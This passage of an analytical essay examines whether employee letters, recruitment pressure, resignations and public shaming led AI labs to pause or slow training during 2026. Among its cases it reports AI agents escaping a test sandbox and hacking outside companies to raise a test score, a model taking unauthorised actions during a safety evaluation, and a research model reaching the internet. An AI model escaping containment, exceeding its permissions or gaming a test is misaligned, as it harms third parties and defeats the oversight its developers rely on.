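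In its immediate response, OpenAI said that "rigorous debate is crucial" but did not accept the four promises. Before the letter, it had already begun removing the harshest terms from its exit agreements, after the news site Vox reported on them in May. It had also announced a new safety committee the week before the letter, according to VentureBeat. The letter can't have caused either change, although some signatories may have helped bring them about by complaining earlier.

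Jacob Hilton, one of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter, credited the company for the new exit terms but thought staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages", as quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. The letter had a clearer effect on politicians. Senator Grassley cited it when he wrote to OpenAI about its confidentiality agreements, and two other members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited it in a letter to Altman.

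### Recruits who explain their choice

Researchers can also put pressure on a lab by refusing to join it. The Maven protesters mentioned recruitment in 2018, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he has deliberately used this pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

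Turning down a job at a rival lab and explaining why could work better than a letter in some respects. The rival has already lost someone it wanted to hire, and the candidate can name one practice it could copy. Nobody has to organise a campaign or persuade thousands of people to agree on a text. The rival's executives also hear the complaint in private, so they can change course without appearing to give in.

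However, Amodei's account is hard to check. He does not name the practices, the companies or how many candidates gave the message, and he has an interest in presenting Anthropic as an example that others follow. A rival might listen politely to a candidate and change nothing, or adopt a practice it had already planned. Amodei describes no case of a company postponing a model's release to attract staff.

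Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that candidates who want a job at Anthropic will praise a safety practice to show that they fit in. The rival would then get a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits.

Suppose ten researchers turn down Northlight for its rival Southmere. Two choose Southmere for its outside testing, and eight choose it for the pay but praised the testing in their interviews. If all ten give testing as their reason, Northlight will think testing matters to five times as many recruits as it does. Northlight may then adopt outside testing, which would be good for safety, but drop it when recruitment hardly improves. It could judge this better by comparing the two pay offers, or by asking candidates before they choose an employer.

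### What weakens the threat to leave

Many employees own shares in their lab, so they lose money if it grows more slowly. Altman said that a mass resignation from OpenAI in November 2023 would have "torched everyone's equity", which was most of the wealth of many staff (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*). Employees can still have this conflict of interest after they leave. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start a competing lab, but in May 2026 he still held an OpenAI stake worth about $7 billion.

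Owning shares doesn't always give employees a financial reason to want a faster release, though. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of a lab's shares. A delay that lowered their value by 1% would cost the engineer $50,000, while a disaster that lowered it by 20% would cost $1 million. Considering only the money, the engineer should support the delay if it reduces the chance of that disaster by more than 5 percentage points. Some people also act against their financial interests. A former OpenAI employee named Markov supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company even though a large part of his savings was in its shares, as he told Fortune (2025).

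Confidentiality terms are a more direct obstacle. Warren and Trahan described OpenAI contracts under which departing employees would lose all the equity they had earned if they ever criticised the company. The people who had been there longest, and probably knew most, therefore had the most to lose by speaking. OpenAI has softened these terms, but Sofia Liguori, an engineer who left Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work, told the BBC that in principle she could also never criticise Google. She spoke anyway, and said that colleagues feared retaliation. Google says it forbids retaliation and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

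When critics leave, the lab loses their skills and their objections. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team working on the long-term safety of its models, soon after Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, left. Jan Leike, the other leader, also resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Researchers who leave in protest can no longer sign the next internal letter or question a launch in a meeting. Those who stay are likely to be more comfortable with the lab's plans, so its staff may look more united even if nobody has changed their mind.

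Employees usually have more influence while they are threatening to leave than after they have left, especially if many of them make the threat together. OpenAI's board gave in when hundreds of employees were threatening to resign, but a lab can often replace a few people who leave months apart.

Departures can also intensify the race between labs. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and later founded Anthropic, which now competes with it. Dario Amodei believes that Anthropic has pulled other labs towards safer practices, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Employees who move to a more careful lab may punish the one they leave, but they do little to reduce competition between the two.

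## The July 2026 employee letter and the pauses around it

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to try to change the AI race without leaving their jobs. Between July and the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed training at least twice, and some people in the industry credited the letter. Accidents explain most of these pauses better. The exception is a postponement that Anthropic announced on 30 November, but the letter is only one of several things that may have encouraged it.

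### A request to the government

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the leading labs believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, the signatories warn, AI may improve faster than anyone can understand or control, and society might then need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

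The letter asks nothing of the labs, so a lab could release a new model every week without going against it. It doesn't ask the government to slow anything down yet, either. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers want mechanisms that would be ready if the need arose. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further in a comment beside his signature, saying he wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

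The request was modest enough to attract people with very different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks that humanity has to slow the race "to survive", while a colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite being "not in favor of stopping". Mowshowitz thinks the organisers could hardly have strengthened the text without losing important signatories. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found it too soft, complaining that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of their tests, while a signatory might mean the end of humanity. Still, the signatories could defend what they had asked for, unlike Gary Marcus, who would not defend the 2023 pause letter's request when he testified to the Senate.

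The letter had about 1,130 names when it appeared and 1,224 a day later. By 19 September *Pacing the Frontier* listed 1,386, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who by then ran his own lab. The organisers had therefore collected about four-fifths of the names before the public saw the text.

Mowshowitz reproduces a count of signatories at three labs on the evening of 28 July:

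| Lab | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The staff figures presumably include salespeople, lawyers and others who don't build models, so the shares of researchers who signed were probably higher. But the 3.3% of OpenAI's staff who signed could not have threatened the company as 97% of staff did in November 2023, and the letter's signatories weren't threatening to leave. They did have seniority. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who helps make the decisions that such a letter might be expected to influence.

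Both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI was more guarded, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress accelerated enough. The next day Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios, and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

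A lab that helped write a letter and praised it the same day can't have felt much reputational pressure from it. Some critics dismissed the letter as self-interest. It could still have worked by letting executives at each lab know that their counterparts elsewhere were worried too, which Schulman gave as his reason for signing. Altman's remark means that OpenAI's leaders knew about the letter before 28 July, so a decision made a few days earlier could, in principle, reflect it.

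### What stopped, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | What stopped or slowed | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI's model training | The break-in |
| 28 July | Employees published their letter | Nothing | |
| 18 August | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause and a slower release for its model Astra | Some reinforcement learning, and Astra's release | The break-in, and Astra's hacking ability |
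| About 1 September | Anthropic disclosed a pause of several weeks | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July |
| 12 September | Leaders of four labs called for a slower pace | Nothing | |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused again | Training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 30 November | Anthropic disclosed a postponement of at least six weeks | The start of training for its next model | Higher standards, with no incident |

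In four of the five rows that record a pause, the company attributed it to an accident. Companies usually announced a pause only after it had begun, and sometimes after it had ended. Anyone dating Anthropic's summer pause by its announcement would place it in September, five weeks after the letter, but the incidents behind it happened in July.

### The summer pauses followed accidents

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. By 29 July, when Mowshowitz wrote about the letter, Altman had described at least a partial halt in a podcast. So OpenAI very probably paused before the letter came out. It would have had to investigate what went wrong even if its staff had signed nothing.

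The measures OpenAI disclosed on 18 August had a second cause. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Altman wrote that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if a model's abilities advanced faster than the work on safety. That earlier promise explains the measures better than the letter does, especially as the signatories had not mentioned Astra. The slower release did not last long, since customers were using Astra by the second week of September.

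Anthropic's pause is harder to date. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it followed two incidents, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

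On 14 August, however, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. If its training pause began soon after the incidents and lasted several weeks, the pause was probably still under way that day. The two statements may be about different models, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but anyone who relied on the August statement would have concluded that Anthropic was carrying on as usual.

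Some of Anthropic's other precautions started well before the letter. The company told Nolan's readers that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, beginning in April. In June it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The letter didn't appear until the end of July, so it can't have caused these steps, which suggest that Anthropic was already becoming more cautious.

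OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributes the September pause to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. That is a more immediate reason than the call for a slower pace that the labs' leaders had made eight days earlier. After July, the company could hardly have ignored a model gaining such access. By September it had also introduced monitoring that, according to Nolan, alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and stops the work automatically if they can't resolve the problem in time. Rules like this make future halts more likely, and OpenAI adopted them because of the break-in.

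### The argument that the letter worked

Not everyone attributes the two labs' summer pauses entirely to the accidents. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon, who had signed the letter, responded to the pauses with "Pacing the frontier success story?" He then added that next time the labs should act "before there's any absurd loss of control events". This rather undermines his first remark, because he is conceding that the labs waited for an accident.

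A better version of Roon's argument is that the break-in started the pauses and the letter made them longer, or easier to admit to. Normally, an executive who stops training has to worry about looking weak and about what rivals will do with the time. After 28 July, executives knew that senior people at all the main competitors except xAI had publicly accepted that the industry might have to slow down. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a change in expectations could be enough to make a lab slow down. Nolan thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun competing to look more attentive to safety, which would give them a reason to publicize a pause.

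The letter also gave OpenAI a list of employees who were worried enough to say so in public. None of them had threatened to resign, but some were probably considering it. The company had just lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety work. One of those two, Joshua Achiam, had signed the letter. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Freedman is an outsider, and he was describing the effect of the pause, not OpenAI's reasons for it. But if OpenAI's executives thought the same, the signatures would have helped them estimate how many more researchers might leave if the company didn't pause.

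The letter could also have lengthened a pause without causing it, if executives had the 350 signatures in mind and gave their engineers a few more days than the repairs needed. Only records of how long OpenAI first planned to pause, and whether it changed that plan after learning of the letter, could show whether something like this happened.

The pauses were also a poor match for the signatories' request, which was for an international system to deliberately slow the whole frontier. Instead, two companies paused separately, each on its own terms. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan the halts were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls, which were the main purpose of the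 extra time.

### The statements of 12 September

The link between the letter and what the labs said next is much clearer. When Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, it mentioned that many of its employees and some of its leaders had signed the letter, and promised to explain within weeks how it would contribute to coordinated pacing. Amodei published that explanation in an essay on 12 September. The same day, leaders of the four biggest labs, including Amodei and Altman, endorsed a slower pace.

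In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because labs were using it to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He linked to the employee letter and used its title as a slogan, but didn't give it as a reason for slowing down.

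The letter probably changed how Amodei expected other people to react. He had signed it himself, so it can hardly have persuaded him that the danger was real. A chief executive who calls for a slowdown risks alienating his own staff and letting rivals overtake him. By September Amodei knew that more than 500 of his employees publicly agreed with him, as did his rivals' top scientists. That may have led him to publish the essay sooner or make it bolder, but he might well have written it anyway after the summer's accidents.

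In the essay, Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its promises and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei called this the key to verifying any agreement on pacing. Of everything the labs did that autumn, this comes closest to what the signatories had asked for, because pacing an industry requires knowing what its members are training. Such access would also make it harder for a lab to cheat on a promise to slow down.

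By the end of November Anthropic had started working with such evaluators, and Amodei noted that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. The letter probably had more influence on this decision than on any of the pauses. But Anthropic had also asked METR to review its summer incidents, so those incidents pushed it toward working with evaluators too.

Amodei used the essay to explain why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He also thought nobody had a good answer for what labs would do with the time. These views suited his interests as the head of a lab, but if he is sincere, no number of signatures would have persuaded him in 2023. The employee letter succeeded in 2026 with people who had already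 changed their minds.

### Anthropic's postponement in November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Anthropic had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

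If that is accurate, the explanation that fits every earlier pause does not fit this one. The obvious alternative is a norm, a shared expectation about how a responsible lab behaves. Amodei's passage on the delay begins with "Pacing the Frontier", so he at least wanted readers to see it as an example of what the employees had called for. The decision also contradicts their letter's claim that competition kept any company from slowing down alone, since this company said it was doing so.

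By late November, though, the summer's accidents, the leaders' statements and the White House accord had also helped create a norm in favour of pacing. Amodei had written in a September essay that labs must slow down, and he would have looked foolish if his own company never did. That essay may have put more pressure on him than the employees' letter did.

Anthropic also came under attack on 18 November, the day before it first sold shares to the public, when a coalition that included the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it raced to build AI that improves itself. They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge timed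 for the share sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026) reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed the statement, and that it had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that they wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in the months before.

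The statement was naming and shaming in the full sense, whereas the July letter had named no company and accused nobody. Judging by the dates, it could have influenced the delay. If the delay is exactly six weeks, Anthropic can't have planned to start before 20 November, two days after the statement, because six weeks from any earlier date would end before January. But a company prepares a large training run long in advance, and Amodei said only that Anthropic had decided "recently". If the delay is longer than six weeks, the original date could have been earlier in November, before the statement.

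The delay isn't what these critics had demanded, either. Another promise in the same essay is closer to their demands. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. This is a small limit on recursive self-improvement, which the protesters wanted to ban. Amodei also proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. If Coxon and the protesters influenced the essay, they more likely influenced the waiting period than the six-week delay.

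Resignations could plausibly influence a company that recruits by advertising its caution, but the effect of any one resignation is hard to isolate. When Coxon spoke at the protest, he could no longer threaten to leave, but he could make the criticism more credible to the people still inside. Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others. Taking that many people off its main product is a substantial sacrifice that its worried employees would notice.

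Money may have made the delay easier. Anthropic had just raised more than $81 billion, so it was in little danger of running short. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, and the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it was announced, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That rise is weak evidence that investors like delays, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Still, if executives expected investors to accept the delay, it was a smaller sacrifice than the earlier example of Northlight would suggest.

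An even more ordinary explanation is that the security work was late. Amodei said that Anthropic had raised its standards and then found that it did not meet them. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a project that had fallen behind schedule, because only Anthropic knew the schedule. The evaluators it has given access might be able to.

Of all the pauses between July and November, this is the one the letter is most likely to have influenced. A general expectation of pacing probably played some part, and the letter helped create that expectation. Nobody knows how much shorter the six-week pause would have been without the letter, and it is reasonable to guess that it would have been just as long.

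OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, picks out the essay's principles that the limits should evolve and that labs should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. He calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a bit harsh, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards could delay a model. But an evolving limit is much harder for critics to check than a start date in January.

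### Training slowed while releases continued

News reports of Anthropic's decision mixed up releasing models with training them. Nolan's headline was about a pause in releasing the next model, but her article described a delay in training it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, listed paused launches among the company's voluntary steps, separately from the training delay. Anthropic may well have done both, but the six weeks apply to pretraining. Labs still have a lot of training and testing to do after that stage, so a run that starts in January instead of November can only affect launches well into 2027.

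Meanwhile, Google released four new models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. That run began at about the time OpenAI's second pause was ending. Google's latest model ranked behind two other recent ones, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had delayed the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, but still released the next one before the end of November. Customers who had read in September that the biggest labs wanted to slow down would have seen little sign of it in these releases.

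These launches show that a lab could endorse pacing without holding back its next product. They don't show that the pauses were fake, because the labs may have done most of the training for the autumn's models before or between them, and Amodei had warned in September that progress would "still seem fast". The letter would count as a success by the number of announced pauses but a failure by the release dates in October and November.

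Even a real delay in training may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's decision. In the median result, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its research in the meantime, and the training run can use whatever the researchers learn before it starts.

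Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since Amodei was measuring what Anthropic might lose to its competitors and Lifland was measuring how much time the world would gain to prepare. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to press a lab to delay, because the lab would fall back by weeks against its competitors to give the public a few more days.

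The 14-day waiting period does better on Lifland's measure. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, the model predicts that AI would take over AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from lawmakers, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland stresses that all these figures are very uncertain. But they suggest that restricting how a lab uses a new model internally, which customers would not notice, can slow dangerous progress more than postponing training for much longer.

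METR estimated in November, after examining internal data and interviewing staff, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If an improvement that took 24 weeks in 2025 now takes 12, losing the full six weeks of the postponement would bring it to 18 weeks, which is still faster than before the letter.

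## When shaming backfires

Public criticism can make a lab behave worse. It could backfire in four ways. Executives might defy the critics and do more of what they condemned. Customers, staff or voters might take the lab's side, making the complaint easier to ignore. The lab might hide its failures so that critics have less to write about. Or the lab might do what critics ask and fall behind a rival that ignores them.

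Political scientists have studied defiance and public support in some depth, but mostly by looking at governments. There is less evidence about concealment, and the best-known accusation about rivals concerns only Elon Musk.

### Defiance

Whether a government defies its critics may depend on who they are. *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Terman, 2023) draws on data from many countries, survey experiments and case studies. In a passage quoted by Inside Story, Terman explains that governments rely on one another for trade, security cooperation and prestige, which a friendly government can withhold if it disapproves. A rival has less to withhold, and the target can dismiss its criticism as an attempt to do harm.

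Criticism from friends works better than criticism from rivals, but friends are reluctant to offer it. Rivals criticise each other constantly and often provoke defiance. Terman concludes in Public Seminar that shaming is "most common in situations where it is least likely to be effective". If she is right, shaming will look ineffective on average even if criticism from friends works well.

A lab's friends, in this sense, are its customers, investors and staff, and its rivals are other labs. Terman's theory implies that xAI would resist when researchers at rival labs complained about Grok 4's missing safety report. Instead, xAI published a report and kept publishing them for later models. European law may have contributed, and this is only one case, but it is a reason not to assume that companies react to competitors as governments react to enemies.

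Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, attributes defiance to the emotions that shaming provokes. Psychologists distinguish guilt, which concerns a bad action, from shame, which implies a defect of character. People who feel that outsiders despise them may fear for their group's independence, and established leaders can then recruit them to resist. Snyder thinks shaming is least likely to backfire when it concerns a specific behaviour that the target can change, comes from inside the group, and avoids condemning attitudes that most of the group holds. Putting pressure on the offender's associates also helps.

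Snyder bases his argument on psychology and earlier research rather than a new test. He did examine Human Rights Watch's ten latest reports as of March 2019, and judged that six to eight of them criticised a government harshly enough to count as shaming. In all ten, the abuse or neglect reflected attitudes widespread in the country, so ordinary citizens might have felt accused too.

By Snyder's criteria, "you released this model without outside testing" is less likely to backfire than "you are not a safe AI company". The critics who attacked Anthropic in November 2026, most of them outsiders, made the second kind of criticism. Yet Anthropic announced a delay in training twelve days later. The criticism may not have caused the delay, but it did not make the company visibly defiant.

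It is hard to find a frontier lab that clearly sped up because critics told it to slow down. If labs accelerated in the year after the pause letter, as Aguirre complained, the success of ChatGPT is enough to explain it.

### Whether the public takes the target's side

A leader may benefit from foreign criticism if voters resent it. Snyder cites Uhuru Kenyatta, who won Kenya's presidency while under indictment by the International Criminal Court, on a platform that attacked the court's "imperialism".

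One election can't show how often this happens, because Kenyatta may have won for other reasons. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested the idea with experiments on American adults. In the first, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris climate agreement and promised to cut carbon emissions by 25%. Each person was randomly assigned to read that the government had then passed no new laws, cut emissions by 5%, or cut them by the full 25%. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself. Everyone then said whether they approved of what the government had done.

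| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Approval in the right-hand column fell by 22 points for the government that had kept part of its promise and hardly changed for the others, so Americans as a whole did not rally behind their government. Republicans' approval of the full cut rose from 59% to 64% when foreigners criticised it, a slight hint of a rally, but a difference that small may be chance. Even Republicans thought less of the partial cut after the shaming.

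The figures also show that shaming can backfire by weakening a government's incentive to make a small cut. Without criticism, a government gains 9 points by going from a partial cut to a full one. If foreigners shame it only when it falls short, it gains about 30, so it has a much stronger reason to make the full cut. But going from no action to a 5% cut gains it only 26 points with shaming, compared with 47 without. A government that could never manage the full cut therefore has less reason to attempt the small one.

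A lab that runs some tests and publishes some results is in a similar position. Criticism may push it to do the rest if it has the resources. If it doesn't, it mostly learns from the criticism that partial efforts get little credit.

Tingley and Tomz also tested the effect of a government's reply. When 1,160 people read that the government had apologised and promised to do more, shaming reduced support for the partly compliant government by 8 points instead of 22. Another 1,214 people read a defiant reply accusing other countries of meddling, which did little to change their opinions. An apology is therefore an easy way to recover most of the lost support, at least until people notice that nothing has changed. Labs that respond to a letter by praising the signatories may be doing so for the same reason.

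In another experiment, criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries, although earlier research on human rights had found that it was. Whether the critic is a friend or a rival may matter more for some issues than for others.

These experiments are good evidence that shaming doesn't generally make people defend the target. But they took place in one democracy and concerned an imaginary government. Tingley and Tomz note that China has answered criticism of its human rights record by accusing Western states of using the issue for political leverage. Citizens who hear mainly that response, through state-controlled media, might react quite differently.

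Americans seem unlikely to form a mass movement to defend AI labs, since most respondents to the 2025 poll opposed building superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe. Customers will defend a product they love, as GPT-4o's users did, but those users were defending it against OpenAI.

### Punishing the lab that owns up

Critics can only condemn failures they know about, and they often learn of them from the lab itself. Suppose a lab finds a serious fault during internal testing. Admitting it would cost $80 million in bad press. Hiding it would cost $500 million if somebody found out and nothing otherwise. Hiding the fault therefore has the lower expected cost if the chance of discovery is below 80/500, or 16%.

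Now suppose critics treat the admission as proof that Northlight is reckless, and the bad press costs it $160 million. The chance of being caught above which admitting a fault costs less than hiding it doubles to 32%. Southmere has found a similar fault and thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught, so the expected cost of hiding it is $100 million. Southmere would have admitted the fault when it expected the bad press to cost $80 million, but after seeing what happened to Northlight, it expects a cost of $160 million and keeps quiet.

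Critics could fix this by also doubling the penalty for concealment to $1 billion, which would bring the threshold back to 16%. They can be harsh with labs that disclose failures, as long as they are much harsher with labs that hide them.

Companies sometimes hide good conduct for the same reason. One participant in Wang and colleagues' interviews described a social media firm with at least 1,000 employees that kept quiet about its work on responsible AI and was too scared to introduce anything that would make that work visible. Fear of criticism had therefore prevented some precautions as well as some publicity.

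An employee of a large entertainment company said that publicity about AI problems makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak lawsuit can force a company to hand over embarrassing documents. The participant meant this as a reason for companies to behave better, but it also gives labs a reason to record fewer of their failures, so that they have less to disclose. Their own engineers would then find it harder to learn from those failures.

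This is weak evidence of a general problem, because only one participant described hiding good work, while all 16 said that fear of bad press had encouraged companies to do more of it. Concealment probably reduces the benefit of criticism more often than it eliminates that benefit.

Concealment might also help explain why fewer AI developers agreed to submit reports to the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025. Some may have decided that cooperating only gave critics more material, though stricter questions and the work involved may also have put them off. OpenAI and Anthropic did continue to disclose incidents in autumn 2026, after a summer of alarming headlines, but some incidents are hard to hide. Hugging Face could have reported the break-in itself, whereas nobody outside a lab would know about a fault that its staff found and fixed before launch.

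Exposure can also make bad conduct look normal. Tingley and Tomz cite research by Carnegie and Carson, who argue that publicising violations of a rule can make breaking it seem less shameful. Even if a critic is right that every lab breaks its safety promises, saying so gives the next lab that breaks one an excuse.

### Did the 2023 letter help Musk?

In the two-lab race, criticism backfired when the lab more sensitive to it slowed down and the other took the lead. Some people suspected that Musk wanted this outcome when he signed the pause letter.

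The dates give Musk's critics some support, because he took the first legal step towards a competitor before he called on OpenAI and others to pause. He registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter. He announced xAI to the public on 12 July, when the six-month pause would still have been in effect.

A pause would also have suited him, because a new company with no model could have spent the six months hiring researchers, buying chips and training any model up to GPT-4's level.

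But the letter could help xAI only by slowing other labs down, and there is little sign that it did, so Musk gained little or nothing from it, whatever his motive. He may have been selfish, sincere or both, because he could fear AI and still want to build it himself. We also can't infer the other signatories' motives from his, since few of them were starting an AI company.

Suspicion about Musk's motives weakened the letter because it gave people who disliked the demand a reason to discuss him instead. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking signatories to declare their financial interests beside their names, as scientists do in journals.

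Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED (2026). When he endorsed a slower pace that September, he had a frontier lab that he could slow down himself.

### Trump and Beijing reject a slowdown

Politicians began to attack the idea of a slower pace almost as soon as the labs' leaders endorsed it on 12 September 2026. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarises three steps that Dario Amodei had proposed. First, labs would admit outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to bring authoritarian ones into a global effort. A lab can take the first step alone, but the other two need help from governments.

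President Trump dismissed the warnings the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". He said there could be some guardrails, but that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". This is the same problem as the two-lab race, but between countries instead of companies.

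*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies saw the labs' concerns as overblown or self-serving, while Congress was divided and inactive. Trump probably didn't adopt this position in response to the letter or the essays, since his administration had long wanted American labs to outpace Chinese ones. The campaign may still have made his position harder to change, because he had defended it in public.

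Trump's remarks were only words, but the campaign needed his help. The White House accord later that month included audits but no limit on speed, which is roughly what one would expect from a president who could accept some guardrails but not a slowdown.

China's foreign ministry also criticized the appeals. *Pacing the Frontier*, a TechRadar feature with the same title as the employee letter, reports that Beijing called them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

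Amodei had made it easier for Guo to object, because the same essay that proposed working with authoritarian governments also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Terman's theory predicts a defiant answer when a rival makes that kind of criticism, and Guo gave one. But he didn't say that China would build AI any faster, and China already had strong reasons to compete, so his statement isn't evidence that Chinese labs changed what they did.

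### The cartel charge and the lawsuit

On 13 September, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks was Trump's AI adviser at the White House until March and still chairs the president's council of science advisers. He said the two companies were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they didn't want it.

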